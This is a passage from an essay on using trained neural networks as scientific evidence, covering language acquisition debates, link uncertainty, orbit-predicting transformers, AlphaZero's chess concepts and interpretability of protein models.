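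Futrell and Mahowald accept that networks learn differently from children but argue that what networks eventually learn may still resemble what adults know. That is possible, but such a resemblance is no evidence that children depend on the same parts of their input as networks do. The work on child-directed speech has left that question open.

### What usage-based theories gain

Even where networks resemble people, linguists disagree about which theory of language the resemblance supports. Futrell and Mahowald believe that the success of language models strengthens the case for usage-based theories, in which grammar emerges from the statistics of language use and its categories have no sharp boundaries. These theories used to be hard to state precisely enough to produce or process a sentence, but language models are working systems that share many of their features.

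One of Futrell and Mahowald's examples is the category of subject. In 2021, Isabel Papadimitriou and colleagues found that BERT represented being a subject as a matter of degree. Going by their results, "the dog" would be a clearer subject in "The dog chased the cat" than in "The dog slept" or "The dog was chased". Another example is "green tea", which means more than "tea that is green" but still gets part of its meaning from each word. Futrell and Mahowald conclude that phrases can be partly built from their words and partly stored whole, and that a network can represent such mixtures.

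In their commentary, Michael Goodale and Salvador Mascarenhas argue that "green tea" has two separate meanings, a literal one that applies to any tea that is green and a conventional one. The two meanings may be more or less similar, but in their view the rule that produces the literal meaning works completely or not at all, rather than by degrees. The example fits both their account and the graded one, so a network's success with it isn't evidence for one over the other.

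Some usage-based linguists also do not accept language models as support for their theory. Bunzeck and colleagues, including Elena Lieven, a leading usage-based researcher, write that Futrell and Mahowald have reduced the theory to frequencies. For usage-based linguists, using language means doing things with other people. A child learns what a word means partly by working out what a speaker intends, while a language model receives only the words. On this view, language models show how much a learner can get from statistical patterns alone, but learning from those patterns is only one part of the theory.

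### Grammar as a real pattern

Futrell and Mahowald do not think usage-based theories make grammatical rules fictitious. They borrow an idea from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who imagined aliens able to predict human behavior perfectly from physics. These aliens could calculate that a certain clump of atoms would move towards a coffee shop. Their prediction would be correct, but they would have missed that the clump is a person who wants coffee, a description that makes the behavior much easier to predict. Dennett calls such a description a real pattern. It leaves out detail but still allows good predictions, including predictions about what would happen if circumstances changed.

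The number 3227/555 is a simple example of such a shortcut. Its decimal form is 5.8144144144…, with 144 repeating forever, so anyone who notices the pattern can work out that the millionth digit after the decimal point is a 4 without calculating the digits before it. Stephen Wolfram suggests that language models succeed because language can also be compressed in this way. Futrell and Mahowald see notions such as "subject" and "plural" as part of the compressed description. In their view, these notions would be real even if the underlying processes in a brain or network were too untidy to contain anything that corresponds neatly to them.

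The real-pattern argument is a good reply to anyone who thinks that neural networks make grammar obsolete. It does little to connect networks with people, though, because two systems can follow the same pattern for different reasons. A train timetable, for example, is a real pattern whether people or computers drive the trains. Millière, in his commentary on Futrell and Mahowald, also finds the notion of a real pattern too permissive, since many stable statistical regularities would qualify. He would rather ask whether a network carries out the steps that a linguistic theory proposes, and test this by swapping the network's internal states between sentences. That would be evidence at Marr's algorithmic level, but only about the network. Researchers would still need evidence from people, such as reading times or errors that the proposed steps predict.

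### Putting a generative theory into a network

Futrell and Mahowald's case for usage-based theories depends on ordinary language models starting without grammatical constraints. McCoy (2026) replies in *Not-So-Strange Love* that researchers can build networks that start with them. Generative linguists, who work in Chomsky's tradition, can therefore also use networks to test their theories.

McCoy's main example is an experiment on syllables that he and his colleagues published in 2020. It used Optimality Theory, a generative theory in which all languages share the same constraints but rank them differently. For example, one constraint favors syllables that begin with a consonant, and another favors keeping every sound of a word. If the second ranks higher, the language allows syllables that begin with a vowel.

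The researchers used meta-learning, which trains a network to become a better learner, instead of writing these constraints into the network. They generated many artificial languages that the theory allows and had the network learn them one after another. After each language, the procedure adjusted the network's starting values so that it would learn other such languages more quickly. The resulting starting values favored languages that fit the theory, in effect giving the network a universal grammar for syllables.

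The resulting network could learn a new language's syllable patterns from 100 examples, while an ordinary network needed 20,000. It also handled words longer than any it had seen. It needed far more examples to learn languages that the theory rules out, but it did eventually learn them.

McCoy suggests two ways to understand this. The network may combine a generative theory's constraints with the soft preferences usually associated with usage-based theories. Or the generative theory may be an idealized description of the network at Marr's computational level, where a language is either possible or not. The network's actual steps, at Marr's algorithmic level, would then allow for degrees.

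Preparing the network cut the number of examples it needed to learn a new language from 20,000 to 100, but the new languages came from the same theory as those used to prepare it. The experiment therefore shows that constraints of this kind help a learner when the languages obey them. It does not show whether human languages obey them or whether children are born with them. The network was also trained on a great many examples during its preparation. That is acceptable if the preparation represents evolution and only the 100 examples represent childhood, but evolution may not have prepared children in this way.

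Extending the method to whole languages has proved harder. McCoy and Thomas Griffiths used it in 2025 to give language models a bias towards certain formal patterns relevant to syntax. Bowers and Mitchell, in their commentary on Futrell and Mahowald, say that this did not make the models much more efficient with data. But McCoy is still right that if networks can have either kind of bias, the success of networks in general cannot support one theory over the other. He adds that ordinary language models may already have some structural biases, from their design or the computer code in their training text.

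### Disagreements about what counts as knowledge

Hao (2025), in *Generative linguistics, Large Language Models, and the social nature of scientific success*, doubts that either side can win by pointing to what networks do. One reason is that every learner has some built-in biases and also learns from data, so the contrast between nature and nurture is unclear. Even the random numbers in an untrained network may favor some patterns, and a larger network is more likely to contain helpful biases by chance.

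The two sides also mean different things by knowing a rule. For generative linguists, a child who knows the question rule has rejected the alternatives. A language model only has to give the wrong question a lower probability than the right one, which it can do without ruling anything out. Examples of correct questions may be enough for the model's task but not for the child's.

Hao's third reason is that many test sentences contain mistakes that only a certain kind of learner would make. "Will the subjects who act as controls will be paid?" is a natural mistake for a learner who forms questions by moving words. Ordinary language models don't move words, so their preference for the correct version may be weak evidence that they have a bias towards phrase structure.

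These are good reasons to be careful about what a test measures, but the dispute can still be settled. Experimenters can choose a rule that both sides recognize, agree on what behavior would count as following it, and include sentences that a learner without the rule would get wrong in a distinctive way. For example, a language model that relies on neighboring words will make different mistakes from one that has learned about phrases.

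### Networks as stand-ins for a theory

Ziv and colleagues propose a more modest use of language models, which does not require them to work as people do. They distinguish three theories of how people learn language:

- **A generative theory:** people have strong biases specific to language.
- **The language-model theory:** people learn as current language models do. Ziv and colleagues attribute this view to Piantadosi and reject it.
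- **A more neutral theory:** people have weaker linguistic biases than generative theories propose but differ from current language models in important ways. They may, for instance, have a grammar that is distinct from their sense of what is likely.

Nobody has yet described a neutral theory in enough detail to calculate what the learner it describes would learn from a child's input. A language model might stand in for that learner, because it too lacks strong linguistic biases. If the model learned a disputed rule from a realistic amount of text, a neutral learner could perhaps learn it as well. The inference from the network to people would then depend on an explicit theory, which would need support from other evidence about people. Millière has a similar role in mind when he describes networks as idealized learners.

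To illustrate the method, Ziv and colleagues tested eight models with very different amounts of training. Assuming a child hears 30,000 words a day, the smallest training set was equivalent to ten months of input and the largest, for a recent Llama model, to more than 800,000 years. They counted even the slightest preference for the grammatical sentence as a success, but still concluded that current models provide no support for a neutral theory for the phenomena they considered.

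When a network stands in for the learner a theory describes, its failure is weak evidence against the theory, since a neutral theory might describe a much better learner than today's networks. Ziv and colleagues would count a strong preference for the grammatical sentence as success even if the model had learned only a flawed approximation of the rule. But success through a shortcut would not suggest that a neutral learner could acquire the rule itself. Supporters of a neutral theory also need to say what their learner has in common with the network, so that others can judge whether the network is a suitable stand-in.

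## Trained networks as evidence in chess, physics and biology

Scientists in other fields also have to show what a network has in common with the thing they want to explain. In *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, the philosopher Emily Sullivan argues that the main obstacle to learning about the world from a network is link uncertainty, her term for a lack of scientific evidence connecting a model to the phenomenon. She thinks this matters more than opacity, which is the more common complaint. Networks are opaque because nobody can follow in detail how a large one turns an input into an output.

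### Link uncertainty

Her first example is Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, which is simple enough to run with coins on a checkerboard. Schelling wanted to know why so many populations are segregated. He used two kinds of coin to represent people of two races, and moved a coin to the nearest empty square whenever more than 70 percent of its neighbors were of the other kind. When no coin had to move any more, the board was segregated. The model showed that segregation could arise from individual preferences alone, but not that real cities had become segregated in this way. Many years later, researchers found some limited evidence for that by studying real populations rather than the model.

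Philosophers call an account of how something could happen a how-possibly explanation. An existence proof from a language model is similar.

Sullivan then compares three neural networks that are about equally opaque:

| What the network does | Evidence linking it to the phenomenon |
|---|---|
| Distinguishes melanomas from healthy moles in photographs | Strong, because doctors already knew that a mole's appearance indicates whether it is dangerous |
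| Predicts many different diseases from medical records | Partial, because some predictions seem to reflect doctors' decisions to order a test |
| Distinguishes gay from straight people in dating-site photographs | Weak, because the network picks up grooming and conventions for profile pictures |

Given five photographs of each person, the third network correctly picked which of two men was gay 91 percent of the time. Its makers took this as support for the theory that hormones before birth influence both sexual orientation and facial features. But the network may have relied on how people pose for a dating site, which hormones do not explain, so its accuracy is weak evidence for the theory. Sullivan concludes that we can learn different things from the three networks because their links to the world differ, not because some are more opaque than others.

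The comparison shows that links matter, but it is a weaker reason to stop worrying about opacity. Sullivan mentions a network that distinguished dogs from wolves by the snow in the background. If the wolves in the test photographs also stand in snow, measuring the network's accuracy does not reveal the problem, and researchers have to find out which parts of the picture the network relies on. Learning how a network works is therefore one way to reduce link uncertainty, as critics of Sullivan's view have pointed out. Sullivan accepts that scientists need a rough idea of what a network responds to, so the disagreement is mainly about how much detail they need.

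Jensen (2026) argues in *Uncertainties about Link Uncertainty* that Sullivan has misidentified what is missing. Scientists can use a network to discover that one thing carries information about another, but they still don't know the causal mechanism that connects them. Jensen calls this gap mechanism uncertainty, and compares networks to phenomenological models, which fit observations without explaining what produces them. Kepler, for example, described the planets' orbits as ellipses, and Newton's law of gravitation later explained why they have that shape.

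### Predicting orbits without the law of gravity

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether a network could get from Kepler to Newton. They simulated ten million solar systems and trained a transformer with 109 million adjustable numbers to predict where the planets would be next. On new solar systems its predictions were almost perfect, with an R² above 0.9999. (R² measures how closely predictions follow the true values, and 1 is a perfect fit.)

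They then trained the network a little further on new tasks, to see how it would extrapolate from a few examples. By Newton's law, the force between a planet and its sun is

F = G × m₁ × m₂ / r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. If the network already represented masses and distances, it should have needed only a few examples of forces to predict the rest. Vafa and colleagues gave it 1 percent of the true forces in our own solar system, and its other predictions were poor.

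To find out whether the model was following some other law, the researchers trained it to predict the strength of the force in 10,000 solar systems. They then used symbolic regression, in which a program searches for a short formula that fits a set of numbers. For five samples of solar systems, the search produced five different formulas. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 × m₁)), which does not include distance. When they repeated the procedure with a model that had been given the true masses, positions and velocities, the search found Newton's law every time.

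A search program will return some formula for almost any set of numbers, so the strange formulas are not evidence that the network learned them as laws of gravity. The disagreement between the formulas is more informative, because it suggests that the network contained no single law for the program to find.

An experiment with the board game Othello suggests how a network can predict well without such a law. Vafa and colleagues took networks that had learned to predict legal moves and trained them to reconstruct the board. The networks often reconstructed it incorrectly, but the incorrect board frequently allowed exactly the same next moves as the real one. The networks had learned only as much about the board as they needed to predict legal moves.

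### Two solutions to the same problem

The failure with orbits depended on the setup, like transformers' early failures on yes/no questions. In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced part of it to how the network received positions. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 tokens, so at the start of training two neighboring positions were as unrelated as two random words. Even after training, the network's internal map of space was too distorted for it to calculate distances reliably.

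Liu and colleagues gave new networks the coordinates as ordinary numbers. They also added small random errors to the past positions during training, so that the networks would learn to cope with their own mistakes. Then they varied how many past positions a network could use, and trained linear probes to look for two kinds of quantity in its internal states:

| Past positions available | R² for the shape of the ellipse | R² for the force |
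|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.998 | about 0.9 |
| 2 | about 0.9 | 0.999 |

With 100 positions, a network can fit an ellipse to the orbit so far and continue the curve, as Kepler might have done. With only two, it has too little of the orbit to do this accurately. But for a short time step Δt, the laws of motion give

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × Δt².

The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, and the last one bends its path towards the sun. To predict well, the network has to compute the acceleration, which depends on the gravitational force.

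The networks that fitted ellipses made more accurate predictions, so choosing the best predictor would have meant choosing a network that represented forces less well. The experiment also gives a reason for caution about the argument that hard problems have few solutions, because networks trained on the same orbits reached two quite different solutions depending only on how much of the past they could use.

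However, limiting a network to two positions builds in a good deal of physics, because researchers must already know that the current and previous positions are enough to determine the next. Liu and colleagues also acknowledge that a probe can only find what researchers think to look for. An astronomer who didn't know Newton's theory of gravity would not have trained a probe to find gravitational force.

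### A formula that no longer needs the network

Lemos, Jeffrey and colleagues (2022), in *Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning*, extracted the law of gravity from a network, but they gave it much more structure in advance. Their data were the positions and velocities of 31 bodies (the Sun, the planets and the larger moons) at half-hour intervals from 1980 to 2013. They trained the network on the first thirty years and held out the last three.

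Their network calculated each body's acceleration as

acceleration of body i = (1 / mᵢ) × the sum of f(i, j) over all other bodies j,

where f is a small neural network that could learn almost any force between two bodies. Training adjusted f and the masses mᵢ together. Dividing by mass builds in Newton's second law, that force equals mass times acceleration. The researchers built in his third law, that every force has an equal and opposite counterpart, by making f(j, i) the negative of f(i, j). They also rotated the solar system at random during training, so that the network would not treat any direction in space as special.

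Symbolic regression then tested more than a hundred million formulas against f. It scored each formula by how much accuracy it gained for its added complexity, and Newton's law of gravitation scored highest. When Lemos and colleagues replaced f with this formula and estimated the masses again, the average error fell from the network's 9.1 percent to 1.6 percent. The largest errors were for bodies that hardly affect the others, as one would expect, since the other bodies' motions carry little information about those masses.

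The experiment answers a narrower question than the one Vafa and colleagues asked. It shows that thirty years of data and the rest of Newton's mechanics are enough to determine the law of gravity, but not that a network would come up with mechanics unaided.

But anyone can test the formula by using it to calculate an orbit and comparing the result with the planet's recorded positions. This test does not depend on understanding the network or on what its makers built into it. Lemos and colleagues ran it on the three years of data they had kept back, and the formula predicted the orbits more accurately than the network it came from.

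### New ideas from a chess program

In physics the researchers knew the right answer beforehand, but in chess they can look for knowledge that people do not yet have, because the best programs play much better than any human. AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself, without using human games. Even so, *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that probes could detect many human chess concepts in its network.

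Some of what a strong network represents may not correspond to any human concept. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues studied a transformer that plays chess at grandmaster level in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025). They could detect concepts such as control of the center with up to 85 percent accuracy in its early layers, but only 50 to 65 percent in its deeper layers. The deeper layers may use ideas unfamiliar to people, or they may store familiar ones in a form that is harder to detect.

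Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for the unfamiliar ideas. AlphaZero chooses a move by using its network to explore many possible continuations. The researchers compared the continuation it preferred with worse ones it had also explored, and searched for a direction v among the network's internal numbers such that

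v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ at every step t.

Here z⁺ₜ is the network's internal state t moves into the preferred continuation, and z⁻ₜ is its state at the same point in a worse one. A direction that meets this condition may represent something that the better plan achieves. For plans that avoid something, they reversed the inequality. Many directions can meet the condition, so they chose one that used as few of the numbers in the internal state as possible.

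They kept only the directions that passed two further tests. Examples of a concept had to help another AI program with no prior knowledge of it improve faster in similar positions. The concept also had to contain information present in AlphaZero's games but not in human ones.

In one example, White's queen and rooks are well placed to attack the black king, and most players would continue the attack by capturing with a rook. AlphaZero instead moves its queen back to the first rank to regroup on the other side of the board. This plan gives Black time to respond, but it is the only one that keeps White's advantage.

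Four top grandmasters tried to solve positions of this kind before and after studying examples of AlphaZero's moves. Schut and colleagues report that afterwards the players seemed better at finding the moves AlphaZero would choose, and that their comments showed they understood its plans. This is remarkable because the players had little left to learn from other people. But a before-and-after comparison of four players is weak evidence that they learned the particular concepts, since they may have improved partly by getting used to AlphaZero's style or to this kind of puzzle.

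The measure also counts a move as correct if it matches AlphaZero's. Chess players can check such a move independently, by analyzing it with an unrelated program or playing out the position many times, so the measure is less circular than it seems. It is harder to check that a set of good moves all depend on one concept. Schut and colleagues describe the concept behind the queen move roughly as "dynamic piece maneuvers that span the chess board", and warn that such labels oversimplify. This description is too loose to determine which move to play in a new position, so nobody can test it as they could test a formula.

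### Predicting a protein's shape and explaining how it folds

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape. AlphaFold, another network from Google DeepMind, predicts the shape from the sequence of amino acids. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) notes that such networks give biologists accurate structures in minutes instead of months, though their inner workings remain unclear. Biologists can compare a predicted structure with one measured in the laboratory, so they can use AlphaFold as a predictor without understanding it. But a predicted structure gives only the final positions of the atoms, and an explanation of folding would have to include how the chain reaches its final shape and which forces guide it.

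Some researchers hope to find biological knowledge inside networks trained on proteins, which *From Mechanistic Interpretability to Mechanistic Biology* (2025) calls "studying the model to study the biology". Simple comparisons already look promising. According to *From conservation scores to language models*, a review of methods for interpreting genetic variants, up to 63 percent of the strongest attention links in protein models connect amino acids that are close together in the folded protein, compared with 1.3 percent expected by chance. The review adds that this correlation does not prove that the models rely on structure.

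Researchers often look further with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks each internal state down into a few of the thousands of features it has learned. They don't have to decide in advance what to look for, as they do with a probe. To interpret a feature, they examine the proteins that activate it most strongly and try to work out what those proteins have in common.

*RumiFold* (2026) describes a model that predicts the shapes of proteins and answers questions about their functions. Its developers compared the model's features with entries for 100,000 proteins in Swiss-Prot, an independent database of what biologists know about proteins. With more than 9,000 possible labels, some features would match by luck, so they ran the same comparison on an untrained control. In the trained model, 13.7 percent of features matched a label, compared with 1.1 percent in the control. Most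 of the trained model's matching features detected members of a known protein family or a known protein part.

The match is good evidence that the features reflect real biology, because the database does not depend on the network. But the database contains only what biologists have already recorded, so it cannot show whether an unmatched feature is a discovery or noise.

Features can also help find gaps in the database. If a feature responds to a known functional site in many proteins, and also to a protein whose entry mentions no such site, that entry may be incomplete. *InterPLM* (2024) used features to fill in missing annotations, and *Towards functional annotation with latent protein language model features* identified at least 491. To help check these, the second paper compared the three-dimensional structures of the regions that activated the same feature. The comparison makes a suggested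 annotation more credible, but only an experiment on the protein can show what the site does.

*Decoding Loss-of-Function Variants with Sparse Concept Features of ESM-2* compared features of a protein model with laboratory tests of mutated proteins. The researchers first identified features that correspond to functional parts of a protein, such as the place where it binds ATP, the molecule that supplies cells with energy. They then looked at mutations that change a single amino acid. The more positions at which a mutation weakened one of these features, the more function the protein had lost in the laboratory tests. The researchers had not used the laboratory results to find the features, so the comparison was an independent check. The correlation shows that the features track something proteins need in order to work, but it does not establish why any one mutation does damage.

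Features can easily seem meaningful when they haven't been tested on fresh data. Evo 2 is a model trained on DNA, and earlier work had found that its features can pick out prophages, stretches of viral DNA inserted into bacterial genomes. *Screening of Biosecurity Features in Metagenomic Data with Evo 2 Probes* (2026) searched 32,768 features for ones that respond to DNA relevant to biosecurity. If each had a one in a thousand chance of looking relevant by accident, about 33 would. The researchers selected and displayed their features using the same data, and they rightly call the results candidate associations that need independent validation.

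### Checking a claim without trusting the network

These cases differ most in whether anyone could check the extracted claim if the network were lost:

| Claim | A check that does not depend on the network |
|---|---|
| Gravity weakens with the square of distance | Calculate orbits and compare them with recorded positions |
| A surprising chess move is the best one | Analyze it with an unrelated program, or play out the position |
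| Several surprising moves depend on one concept | None until someone can state the concept precisely |
| A protein has an unrecorded binding site | Test the protein in the laboratory |
| Children learn a rule from certain sentences | Only indirect ones, because nobody can remove the sentences from a childhood |

A machine-generated mathematical proof is even easier to assess, because a reader or a simple program can check it line by line, regardless of how the machine found it.

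Linguists can check a suggested rule of English almost as easily, by asking speakers about new sentences. Claims about learning are harder to check. Retraining networks without phrases such as "a few days" showed that they had learned "a beautiful five days" partly from those phrases. To find out whether children do the same, linguists would have to test consequences of the claim, such as whether children who hear more phrases like "a few days" accept "a beautiful five days" at an earlier age. Those children probably also hear more English of every kind, so even a clear result would be harder to interpret than an orbit.
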